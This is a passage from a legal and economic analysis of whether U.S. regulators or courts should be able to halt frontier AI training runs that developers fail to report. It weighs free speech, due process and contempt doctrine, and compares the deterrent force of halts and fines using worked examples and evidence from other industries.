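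But the gain in speed would be small. A TRO that took three days would stop the example run on day 43 instead of day 40. In those three days, the run would perform about 10^25 operations, or 3 percent of its planned total. The government would gain more by avoiding the courts' test for an injunction, which it would probably fail if the only thing missing was the company's disclosure statement. Congress could relax that test and still require a judge's order.

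Officials could also abuse a power to order halts over paperwork violations more easily than one based on danger. Most large companies file something late eventually, so an official who wanted to punish a developer could wait for its next late filing. The June case makes this worry realistic. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in litigation with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order.

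Mine safety law suggests ways to limit an agency's power to halt a training run. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected part of a mine, except those needed to fix it. For most violations, the inspector must first issue a citation with a deadline. If the operator misses the deadline and the inspector sees no reason to extend it, the inspector can order people out of the area the violation affects. The operator can contest either order before an independent commission. The act also requires inspectors to withdraw any miner who hasn't had the required safety training, even when there is no imminent danger. An unreported run is more like an ordinary violation or a lack of required training than an imminent danger. This favors setting a deadline before any halt.

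The Commerce Department's temporary denial orders are harsher. They bar a company from taking part in exports when the department finds this necessary to prevent an imminent violation of export rules. An official can issue a renewable 180-day order without hearing the company. The company can appeal, but another official of the same department makes the final decision. Because the order rests on a likely violation, the department doesn't have to prove that a particular shipment would cause harm. A 180-day order would be excessive for a missing AI report, since it would last twice as long as the whole example run and cost $864 million in idle chips.

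If Congress wanted an agency to be able to halt unreported runs, it should use the mine-safety sequence with a much shorter time limit. The official would demand the report within 48 hours and could stop the training for up to seven days if the developer missed the deadline. Only a judge could extend the halt. In the example, the demand would arrive on day 40, training would stop on day 42, and the halt would expire on day 49 unless a court had acted. The developer could lose at most $33.6 million from idle chips before a judge was involved.

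An agency should be able to order a halt without a court only when a developer has not filed a notice describing the run, and the halt should end automatically when the developer files it. A developer that believes its run is below the reporting threshold would have no notice to file, so it should be able to end the halt by stating the run's size under oath and handing over the logs that prove it.

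## Free speech and due process limits

A halt can violate the Constitution even if a statute authorizes it. A developer could argue under the First Amendment that the government had no right to demand the report it failed to file, or that stopping the training run amounts to censorship. It could also argue under the due process clause that officials must hear its side before they idle its chips.

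### Whether the government can demand the report

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, so the government has to justify any law that compels disclosure. How strong the justification must be depends on what the company has to disclose.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. A state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Other rules about commercial speech usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.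 Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, most of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own and because abortion is controversial. An AI developer could argue that the risks of AI are also controversial.

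Both cases concerned statements to the public, while the filing an AI developer failed to make is often a report to officials. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, discussed that difference in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law requiring drug companies to explain certain price increases to a state agency. The judges saw good reasons to reserve strict scrutiny for reporting requirements that force a company to make a political or ideological statement. They didn't adopt that rule, because the Oregon law survived intermediate scrutiny.

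The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In June 2026 the justices invited the federal government's views, a step that often precedes a decision to hear a case. Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed a brief supporting the challenge, according to Morgan (2026) in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, a commentary from a group that opposes the law.

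The Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from predictions on November 9, 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court held that the state could probably require large companies to report emissions from their own operations, but probably not to report emissions from suppliers and customers or publish reports on the financial risks of climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and to make value judgments about how to respond to climate change.

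A law requiring notice of a training run's start date, location, chips and planned operations would compel disclosure of facts about the developer's own activities. The disclosure statement in the FRONTIER Act requires even simpler facts. A requirement to publish assessments of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it compels predictions about a disputed subject. The government could reply that the assessments concern the developer's own product, and its reply would be stronger if it required test results instead of opinions.

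The developer would still have one good argument against a confidential notice. The court treated the emissions reports as commercial speech because they help investors decide where to invest. A notice that only officials read doesn't help anyone buy or invest, so a judge might classify it as noncommercial and apply strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit thought that result would be odd, because a company would get more protection for a report to an agency than for the same facts in an advertisement. It also pointed to two other appeals courts that had refused to treat reports to the government as compelled speech, one in a case about a tax form on cash payments and the other in a case about investment managers' holdings.

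A legislature that wants halts to survive this kind of challenge should make them depend only on the factual items, in a separate clause that stays in force if a court strikes down the rest of the law. In the climate case, the appeals court sent the question of whether the emissions law could stand without its invalid part back to the lower court. If it can't, the valid reporting duties will be struck down too.

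### xAI's suit over training data

*xAI v. Bonta* is the leading case about compelled disclosure by AI developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a brief summary the day after suing.

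xAI argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. It also argued that only competitors would use the disclosed details, because consumers care about how a model performs.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found that xAI's trade secret argument described the industry in general terms and didn't show that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also argued that the law was vague because it didn't define "dataset", but he noted that the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint.

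The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Because AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, strict scrutiny would apply unless the summaries were commercial speech. Judge Bernal found that they probably were, since they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. He did not decide whether the law required more than necessary.

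Loring (2026), in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy its business secrets. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could still set a precedent that weakens transparency laws nationwide.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. The free-speech group behind the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) filed a brief on the state's side, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about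 commercial products.

A run notice filed in confidence would be easier to defend against the trade-secret claim than AB 2013 is, because competitors wouldn't see it. The developer in the example would also be in a weaker position than xAI. A company that objects to a report can sue before training starts, but this developer started training without filing the report or suing.

### Whether a halt is a prior restraint

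A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An injunction against speech is the classic example of a prior restraint, so a developer would benefit greatly from persuading a judge that its model is speech.

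Its lawyers would begin with three cases about computer code:

- In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), the government had told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was expression and the licensing rule a prior restraint, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed no court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding.
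- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned encryption exports, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that what code does may still justify regulating it.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. A third appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an injunction against posting the program because the order was aimed at what the code did and not at any idea it expressed.

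These cases help a developer that wants to publish something much more than one that wants to keep training, because all three disputes were about giving code to other people. The reasoning in *Junger* also applies poorly to model weights, since programmers can read source code but can't learn much by reading billions of numbers.

The government's best-known success in stopping the publication of technical information is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin issued a temporary restraining order on March 9, 1979 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He reasoned that publication could cause grave and irreparable harm by helping other countries build the bomb, and that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. On September 16, before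 the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information. The next day, the government asked to drop the case. The magazine ran the article in its November issue.

*The Progressive* shows that a judge may restrain technical speech for months when the danger seems great enough. But no higher court approved the order, and the judge had sworn statements from officials who knew what the article contained. On day 40 of the example run, officials know almost nothing about the model. The case would therefore help the government more in a dispute about a dangerous model than in one about a missing filing.

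### Training as conduct

In a case over an unreported run, the government would argue that training is conduct rather than speech, because chips are performing calculations in a closed building and nobody receives a message while the run continues. The developer could answer that the First Amendment protects making speech as well as distributing it, so officials can't stop a film halfway through shooting. This is a serious argument if a model's eventual answers are speech, but the developer would have to show that an unfinished set of weights is more like an unfinished film than like a printing press, which is a tool for producing speech.

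Even if training has some protection, the reason for the halt matters. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped book sales, but the reason for it had nothing to do with the books. A halt over a missing filing is similar, because the order would be the same whether the developer was training a poetry generator or a chemistry assistant. But the comparison isn't exact, since the prostitution law applied to every kind of building, while a frontier AI law applies only to companies that make AI models.

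A judge who thought that difference mattered would look next to *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protesters outside a Florida abortion clinic. The Supreme Court held that an injunction isn't a prior restraint merely because it limits expression. When a court issues one because of earlier unlawful conduct rather than a message, the order must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest.

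Under *Madsen*, an injunction ordering the developer in the example to file would almost certainly be lawful. An immediate halt would be harder to defend unless the developer had already disobeyed an order to file. In *Madsen*, the protesters had obstructed the clinic despite a narrower injunction, and the Supreme Court took that into account when it upheld part of the broader one.

A halt also has to end once the developer's report is complete, regardless of its content. If officials can reject a complete report because they dislike the developer's safety plans or its views on AI risk, the reporting requirement becomes a licensing requirement for training, and the developer's comparison with *Bernstein* becomes much stronger. An order that lapses automatically when the report is complete avoids most of that problem.

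### Training, internal use and release

The developer's speech argument gets stronger as the model gets closer to an audience:

| What the order stops | Strongest speech argument | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Making a model is a step toward producing speech | Weak |
| Internal use | Staff have a right to receive the model's answers | Weak to moderate |
| Public access to a hosted model | Users have a right to receive its answers | Moderate |
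| Publication of the weights | Weights are code, and publishing code is speech | Strongest |

Internal use covers very different activities. An engineer who asks the model to summarize research is receiving information, while one who lets it run experiments on the cluster is mostly operating a machine. The order could treat the two differently, but a judge would probably find that impractical for a halt lasting a few days.

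First Amendment limits on an order cutting off public access to a model depend largely on whether the model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared, at that early stage of the case, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. A developer could make the same argument if a court cut off access to a public model.

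In 2026, xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images of people, arguing that the law restricted speech because of its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, so the decision doesn't establish how much protection AI-generated images have as speech. xAI appealed.

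The developer's employees are certainly speaking when they talk to journalists or testify to Congress, whether or not courts treat models as speech. A halt order shouldn't forbid them to describe the model or criticize the halt. Such a ban would be an ordinary prior restraint, and the government could rarely justify it on the ground that the developer failed to report the training run.

### Stopping a run before a hearing

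The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Due process normally means notice and some kind of hearing before the loss. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out three things to weigh when deciding how much process a person is owed:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it; and
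3. the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because the decision to end his benefits rested on medical reports that were usually reliable, and partly because he could recover the withheld benefits if he won later. A wrongly halted developer usually can't recover its idle costs from the federal government, so in that respect it has a stronger case than Eldridge did for a hearing beforehand.

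In the example, the private interest is $4.8 million a day. The court is unlikely to be wrong about whether the agency received a filing, but more likely to be wrong about whether the run had passed 10^26 operations. A short hearing could help a lot with the question about operations, because the developer has the logs. A two-day delay would do little harm to the government's interest, since two more days of training are 2.2 percent of the planned run.

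Suppose that one in ten agency halts issued without warning would be mistaken, and that a hearing with two days to respond would cut this to one in fifty. If each halt lasts seven days and costs $33.6 million, the expected loss from mistakes would fall from $3.36 million per halt to about $670,000. With these invented error rates, the hearing would be worthwhile unless two extra days of training did more than about $2.7 million of harm on average. Harm on that scale is plausible if the model is dangerous, but hard to show if the only violation is a missing company address.

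The government can act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), coal companies challenged a law that required federal inspectors to stop surface mining immediately if it endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure because protecting health and safety justified acting before a hearing, the law gave inspectors a reasonably specific standard, and operators could get a prompt review afterward. Officials had overturned some inspectors' orders, but the Court held that the possibility of error didn't make the whole procedure unconstitutional.

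*Hodel* would support an agency halt based on evidence that a model was about to cause serious harm. It gives much less support to one based only on a missing report, which isn't in itself an emergency. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the government should have given a homeowner a hearing before seizing his house over a drug offense. Unlike a yacht, which the Court had earlier let officials seize without warning, a house can't be moved out of reach. A data center can't easily be moved either, but the model weights stored in it are easier to move than a yacht. Evidence that staff were copying the weights elsewhere would help the government justify acting without a hearing.

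### A TRO compared with an agency halt

A TRO issued without notice also stops a developer before it has been heard, but an independent judge has at least examined sworn evidence. The provisional order in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has weaker safeguards than either the TRO or the mining orders in *Hodel*:

| | TRO without notice | Mining order in *Hodel* | FRONTIER Act provisional order |
|---|---|---|---|
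| Who issues it | Judge | Federal inspector | Secretary of Commerce |
| First way to contest it | Motion on two days' notice | Request for temporary relief, answered within 5 days | Hearing, decided within 30 days of the request |
| Time limit | 14 days, normally extendable once | 30 days, unless officials hold a hearing at or near the mine | 45 days |
| Access to a court | From the start | After the department's review | Constitutional claims only, until a final order |

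The 30-day wait is the part most vulnerable to legal challenge. A court might accept it for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but would be less likely to if the developer had offered on the first day to prove that the Secretary had the wrong model. Congress could reduce the risk by copying the mining law's five-day deadline.

The timing rules are stricter if the halt restricts speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that screened films before release, the Supreme Court required censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. An emergency order that stopped a developer from publishing weights for 45 days, during which no judge could examine the evidence, would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

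The First Amendment can also limit a judge's power to issue an order without notifying the other side. In *Carroll v. President and Commissioners of Princess Anne* (1968), a Maryland court had banned a white-supremacist group's rally without trying to notify the group. The Supreme Court held that a court can't issue such an order without notice unless the officials seeking it show that they couldn't reach the other side. A government lawyer who wants to stop a release should therefore contact the developer first, even if Rule 65 might allow an order without notice.

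### Obeying an order that may be wrong

Under the collateral bar rule, a developer generally has to obey an injunction until a court lifts it, even if the order violates the Constitution. If the developer disobeys, it can't defend itself against criminal contempt by proving that the judge was wrong.

The leading case is *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963 an Alabama judge, without hearing from the other side, ordered Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders not to march without a permit. They marched anyway, and the judge sentenced them to five days in jail and fines of $50. The Supreme Court upheld the punishments 5–4 because the marchers hadn't first asked a court to lift the order. Two years later, in a related case, the Court held that officials had applied the city's permit law unconstitutionally.

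A party that defies a court order may be able to defend itself in narrow circumstances, such as when the court had no jurisdiction, the order was transparently invalid, or the party had tried to challenge the order and met only delay. In the 1980s, a federal appeals court applied the exception for transparently invalid orders to a Rhode Island newspaper that had defied an order not to publish a story. The court later added that a publisher should normally seek emergency relief from an appeals court first. An AI developer could hardly call a halt to training transparently invalid, because no court has decided whether training is speech.

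The rule is less strict for civil contempt. If an appeals court overturns the injunction, civil contempt fines are normally canceled too, while fines and prison terms for criminal contempt can stand.

A company that violates an agency order, by contrast, can often defend itself against a government suit for penalties by arguing that the order was invalid, although Congress can remove that defense if it provides another way to challenge the order. A developer confident that an agency had made a mistake might therefore keep training. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it would risk penalties of up to $10 million a day and, for willful violations, prison.

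The collateral bar rule makes a mistaken injunction more expensive because the developer can't safely limit its losses by ignoring the order. Suppose a judge halts the example run on day 43, and an appeals court needs ten days to decide that the order was wrong. A developer that obeys loses $48 million that it will probably never recover. One that keeps training avoids the loss, but its executives could be convicted of criminal contempt even though the appeals court agreed with them.

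A judge could reduce this risk by delaying the halt to training for 48 hours so that the developer can ask the appeals court for a stay. The judge should still ban copying or publishing the weights immediately, because the developer might use the delay to do either.

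## Whether the threat of a halt deters more than a fine

A halt stops one training run, but the threat of a halt might persuade other developers to file their reports on time. The threat of a fine might do the same, and imposing one would not leave 100,000 chips idle. The case for adding halts to a reporting law therefore depends partly on which threat developers would take more seriously.

### The expected cost of each threat

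Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*, which treats an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the severity of the punishment multiplied by its probability. A company that could gain $10 million by breaking a rule would break it if it faced a one in ten chance of losing $50 million, because its expected loss would be only $5 million.

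For an unreported run, the expected costs are

> halt = P(found before the run ends) × P(order granted) × (idle cost + value of delay)

> fine = P(ever found) × P(liability) × amount

The value of delay is what the developer loses because its model is late. An agency can stop a run only if it finds the run before training ends, but it has much longer to seek a fine, since the federal government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty.

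The example run passes the threshold on day 29 and continues for another 61 days. To compare the two penalties, we can use invented odds. Suppose the agency has a 40 percent chance of finding such a run in time to stop it, and a judge would then order a halt in half of those cases. The chance of a halt is then 20 percent. Suppose also that the agency has a 75 percent chance of ever finding the run and an 80 percent chance of then proving liability. The chance of a fine is then 60 percent.

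The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets two daily fines for reporting failures: $10,000 for training without a disclosure statement, and a general penalty of up to $1 million for violating section 4.

| Sanction | Cost if it happens | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $10,000 a day | $610,000 | 60% | $0.37 million |
| Fine of $1 million a day | $61 million | 60% | $36.6 million |
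| 30-day halt, idle chips only | $144 million | 20% | $28.8 million |

The halt is a far stronger threat than the smaller fine but slightly weaker than the larger one. It would match the larger fine if the chance of a halt rose to about 25 percent.

The developer in the example would probably face the smaller fine. The Attorney General could argue that the general penalty applies too, because the disclosure requirement is part of section 4. But courts usually apply a specific penalty over a general one when the two conflict. The larger fine better indicates what a developer might face under a law that required notice of each run and set no separate penalty for failing to give it.

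A 30-day halt would also be unlikely if only the disclosure statement was missing. If the developer needed four hours to complete it and officials took a day to check it, the idle chips would cost $5.6 million. At a 20 percent chance of a halt, the expected cost would be $1.1 million, still about three times the expected cost of the $10,000 daily fine. The 30-day figure fits a law that requires the developer to describe the run and then wait while officials study the notice.

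### Adding the value of delay

A successful developer could lose more from a delayed model than from idle chips. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.5 billion every 30 days, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10 percent, and half of the increase would remain after the cost of running it, a 30-day delay would cost about $277 million and the whole halt about $421 million.

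The comparison now depends mostly on the odds:

| Situation | Chance of halt | Chance of fine | Halt, idle chips only | Halt with delay | Fine of $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 20% | 60% | $28.8 million | $84.2 million | $36.6 million |
| Early detection and a willing judge | 50% | 80% | $72 million | $210.6 million | $48.8 million |
| Run hidden until it ends | 5% | 60% | $7.2 million | $21.1 million | $36.6 million |
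| Run hidden for years | 5% | 15% | $7.2 million | $21.1 million | $9.2 million |

The expected cost of the $10,000 daily fine stays below $0.5 million in every row. Under the original assumptions, a delay worth $39 million, or 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue over 30 days, would be enough to make the halt a greater threat than the $1 million daily fine. But for a developer that can hide its run for 90 days, the fine is the greater threat, because officials can still collect it afterward.

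The cost of delay varies a lot between developers. A company just above the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a month, so it would lose few sales, though it might lose its next round of investment if its model were late. The cost of idle chips varies too. If the developer could move its chips to experiments after five days, as in the earlier calculation, the halt would cost $54 million in idle time and the expected cost would fall to $10.8 million.

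A halt also can't deter a developer that wants to avoid a waiting period of the same length. Suppose a law required notice 30 days before training, and a developer that hadn't planned for the wait already had its chips ready. Filing would certainly delay it by 30 days, while a 30-day halt would delay it only if officials caught it and a judge agreed. If the chance of that were 20 percent, the halt would have to last 150 days to cancel out the advantage of not filing. That is longer than the run itself, so the law would also need a substantial fine.

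Using both sanctions would raise the expected cost, but to less than the sum of the two, because a halt on day 43 would end the unlawful training after 14 days of fines instead of 61. If every halted developer also paid the $1 million daily fine, the combined expected cost would be about $56 million, counting only idle chips as the cost of the halt.

### Prices and prohibitions

A developer can treat a known fine as one more cost of training. The example run uses $432 million of chip time, and a $610,000 fine would add 0.14 percent to that. The penalties in current laws and bills differ enormously:

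| Law or bill | Reporting failure | Penalty | Total for 61 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | No disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | $61,000 |
| FRONTIER Act | No disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | $610,000 |
| California's SB 53 | Missing public document or incident report | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a single violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Other failures under section 4 | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $61 million |
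| AI Kill Switch Act | Unreported incident | Up to $2 million a day | Up to $122 million |
| EU AI Act | Failure to notify the Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | Up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue |

In a 1972 article on property rules and liability rules, Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the legal difference between paying for a violation and having to stop it. A property rule forbids anyone to take what the law protects without the holder's consent, while a liability rule lets anyone take it by paying an amount that the state sets. If a factory's smoke drifts over a house, an injunction protects the homeowner with a property rule, because the factory must stop or reach an agreement with the homeowner. Damages let the factory continue if it pays an amount that the court sets.

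A small daily fine works much like a liability rule, since a developer can buy 61 days of secrecy for $610,000. An injunction removes that option. The comparison isn't perfect because the government doesn't own the missing information, and lawmakers intend a fine as punishment. Calabresi and Melamed argued that the law punishes thieves by more than the value of what they take because theft would otherwise become a forced sale. A large enough fine can therefore protect a property rule.

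Robert Cooter drew a similar distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what someone pays for doing something the law permits, while a sanction is a loss the law imposes for doing something it forbids. Cooter argued that officials should use prices when they can measure the harm an activity causes but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people ought to do but can't easily measure the harm from disobedience. Reporting a training run fits the second case because officials can tell whether a developer filed a report but can't put a dollar value on the information a missing report would have given them.

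An order backed by contempt is a sanction in Cooter's sense, because the fines can keep rising and the developer can't predict what defiance will cost. A statutory penalty can have the same effect if it is large and rises with each violation, but $10,000 a day is too low for that.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) gives some support to the worry about small fines. It describes an experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents probably stopped feeling guilty about keeping teachers waiting once they could pay for it. Such guilt may never have restrained a large company with lawyers, so the result is only suggestive for AI developers.

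Still, a higher fine could produce the same expected cost as a halt. Under the original assumptions, a fine of $2.3 million a day would match the full $84.2 million. Becker preferred fines where they were practical because they transfer money, whereas other punishments use up resources. A halt leaves chips idle, which is a loss to everyone. A legislature that only wanted deterrence could therefore raise the fine instead of authorizing halts.

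A fine deters only developers that can pay it. A new company that has spent its investors' money on computing power might be unable to pay a $140 million fine. A fine also doesn't give officials the report while they can still act on it. The case for halts is therefore strongest when a developer has little money to lose, or when officials need the information before training ends.

### Evidence from other industries

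No known study compares halts with fines for the same violation while keeping the chance of detection and the size of the loss equal. The best evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns enforcement programs that combined several sanctions.

#### Embargoes on Brazilian farmland

Brazil's environmental agency can fine a landowner for illegal clearing, confiscate equipment, or embargo the land, which forbids farming there. Sousa (2016), in *Decreasing Deforestation in the Southern Brazilian Amazon*, studied all three penalties in 84 municipalities of Mato Grosso from 2004 to 2012. He extended Becker's model by multiplying the fine by the share that the government collects. In Mato Grosso, the government collected less than 1 percent of the value of the fines, partly because landowners could appeal repeatedly.

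The embargoes looked more effective than the fines. Of 686 embargoed properties that still had forest, 495 lost no more of it afterward. Across the municipalities, 10 percent more embargoes went with 4.1 percent less deforestation, and 10 percent higher fines per hectare went with 2.5 percent less. In another model, which counted only the fines that landowners were paying, the figure for fines was 1.3 percent.

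These are correlations, and a 10 percent rise in the number of embargoes isn't equivalent to a 10 percent rise in fines. An embargo also put the property on a public list and restricted the owner's access to rural credit. Some of its effect may have come from lenders and buyers rather than from the ban on farming.

Silva (2022) found much weaker compliance with embargoes that the government imposed across the Brazilian Amazon between 2008 and 2017. Forest was recovering on only 13.1 percent of the embargoed areas, and landowners were still farming or grazing cattle on the rest. The two results are compatible, because Sousa measured whether owners cleared more forest, while Silva measured whether they gave up land they had already cleared. An AI developer might similarly end an unreported run but secretly keep using its last checkpoint.

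*The Impacts of Infringement Notices on Deforestation*, a University of São Paulo monograph, estimated the effects of fines and embargoes separately across the Brazilian Amazon and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Sousa. Fines reduced the growth of deforestation in the next period by up to 6.6 percent, while embargoes had no statistically significant effect.

The study with the strongest design, *DETERring Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Rocha 2017), can't settle the disagreement. It uses the fact that the government's monitoring satellites can't see through clouds. Cloudier places received less enforcement for reasons unrelated to how much their landowners wanted to clear, so the study could estimate the effect of enforcement on deforestation. Stricter enforcement deterred deforestation, but the study used fines as a measure of all enforcement, so its result includes the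 effects of embargoes and confiscations.

#### Holds on clothing shipments

American labor law lets the government stop shipments of "hot goods", products made in violation of wage or child-labor rules. In the late 1990s, a sewing contractor in Los Angeles or New York had less than a one in ten chance of being inspected in a given year, and the typical penalty was about $1,100. A shop with 35 workers could save almost $12,000 a year by underpaying them. Becker's model predicts widespread violations when the expected penalty is so much smaller than the gain.

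When the Labor Department held a clothing brand's goods, the main threat was delay. Retailers wanted new stock within days, so the brand could lose orders worth far more than the unpaid wages. The department would release the goods if the brand agreed to monitor its contractors. *Improving Labor Standards in the Apparel Industry* (Weil 2004) found that strict monitoring was associated with significantly fewer and less severe minimum-wage violations. The study measured the monitoring, not the shipment holds that helped produce it, so it is only indirect evidence that the threat of a halt deters violations.

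Courts have enforced such holds quickly when a company resisted. *Garment Manufacturer Sells 'Hot Goods' to Charlotte Russe That Prompts Restraining Order* (U.S. Department of Labor) describes a temporary restraining order that stopped a Los Angeles manufacturer from shipping clothes to a retailer. After a hold on its contractors' goods, the brand Beyond Yoga agreed to pay $582,317 in back wages and an equal amount in damages, and to set up a monitoring program (U.S. Department of Labor, 2024).

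But the U.S. Department of Labor (2016) was still finding widespread minimum-wage violations in Southern California's garment industry after more than 1,000 investigations in five years. New contractors open constantly, and the government can inspect only a few of them. Frontier developers are far fewer and much larger, so an AI agency might find it easier to make the threat of a halt believable.

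#### Repeat violations at mines and factories

Mine inspectors can close part of a mine if its operator keeps breaking safety rules. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the government first gives the operator written notice of a pattern of serious violations. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days, the government can order miners out of the affected area. Each new serious violation can then lead to another withdrawal order until the mine passes a complete inspection.

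The law firm article *Recognizing the Signs of Ramped-Up MSHA Enforcement*, published on Mondaq, calls this power arguably the most stringent tool Congress gave the mine-safety agency. Yet ISHN's *After 30 years MSHA brings out the heavy hammer* reports that the agency took about three decades to use it, so operators had little reason to fear it during that time. A halt clause in an AI law could also fail to deter developers if prosecutors thought it too drastic to use.

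*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides better numbers on escalation, though not on halts, from the EPA's enforcement of air-pollution rules at American industrial plants. The agency classes plants with repeated or serious violations as "high priority violators", then inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix the problem. For example, a Texas oil refinery paid double the usual fine for a small leak because it was already a high priority violator, and it lost that status only after investing in pollution controls.

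The researchers used more than 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013 to estimate what fines, inspections and new equipment cost the plants. They then simulated a system in which fines didn't rise with a plant's status. Pollution damage would increase by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage constant, the EPA would have to raise total fines by 519 percent.

In an earlier version of their paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) estimated that high priority violator status was itself as bad for a plant as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps because it damaged the plant's reputation. Making fines rise even faster would have changed little.

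This supports starting with a mild sanction and keeping a severe one for companies that don't respond, but it doesn't show that the severe sanction should be a halt. Factories also face inspections year after year, so they have many chances to respond to rising penalties. A developer might train only one or two frontier models a year and finish the first before officials raised the penalty.

#### Fines for unreported mergers

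Merger law is the closest match to an AI reporting law because it combines a daily fine with a bar on closing a deal before filing. The maximum fine is more than $50,000 a day, about five times the FRONTIER Act's fine for a missing disclosure statement. Companies typically report roughly 2,000 deals a year, and the agencies fine only a few violators. That suggests good compliance, though a merger between large companies is also hard to hide.

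Fines for violating merger waiting periods look small next to the value of the deals. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business before the waiting period ended. That was 0.4 percent of the deal's value of about $1.4 billion. Canon and Toshiba paid $5 million in 2019, less than 0.1 percent of a sale worth about $6 billion. Companies probably follow the waiting-period rule for other reasons, such as the risk that officials will challenge the merger, but no one has measured how much each reason contributes.

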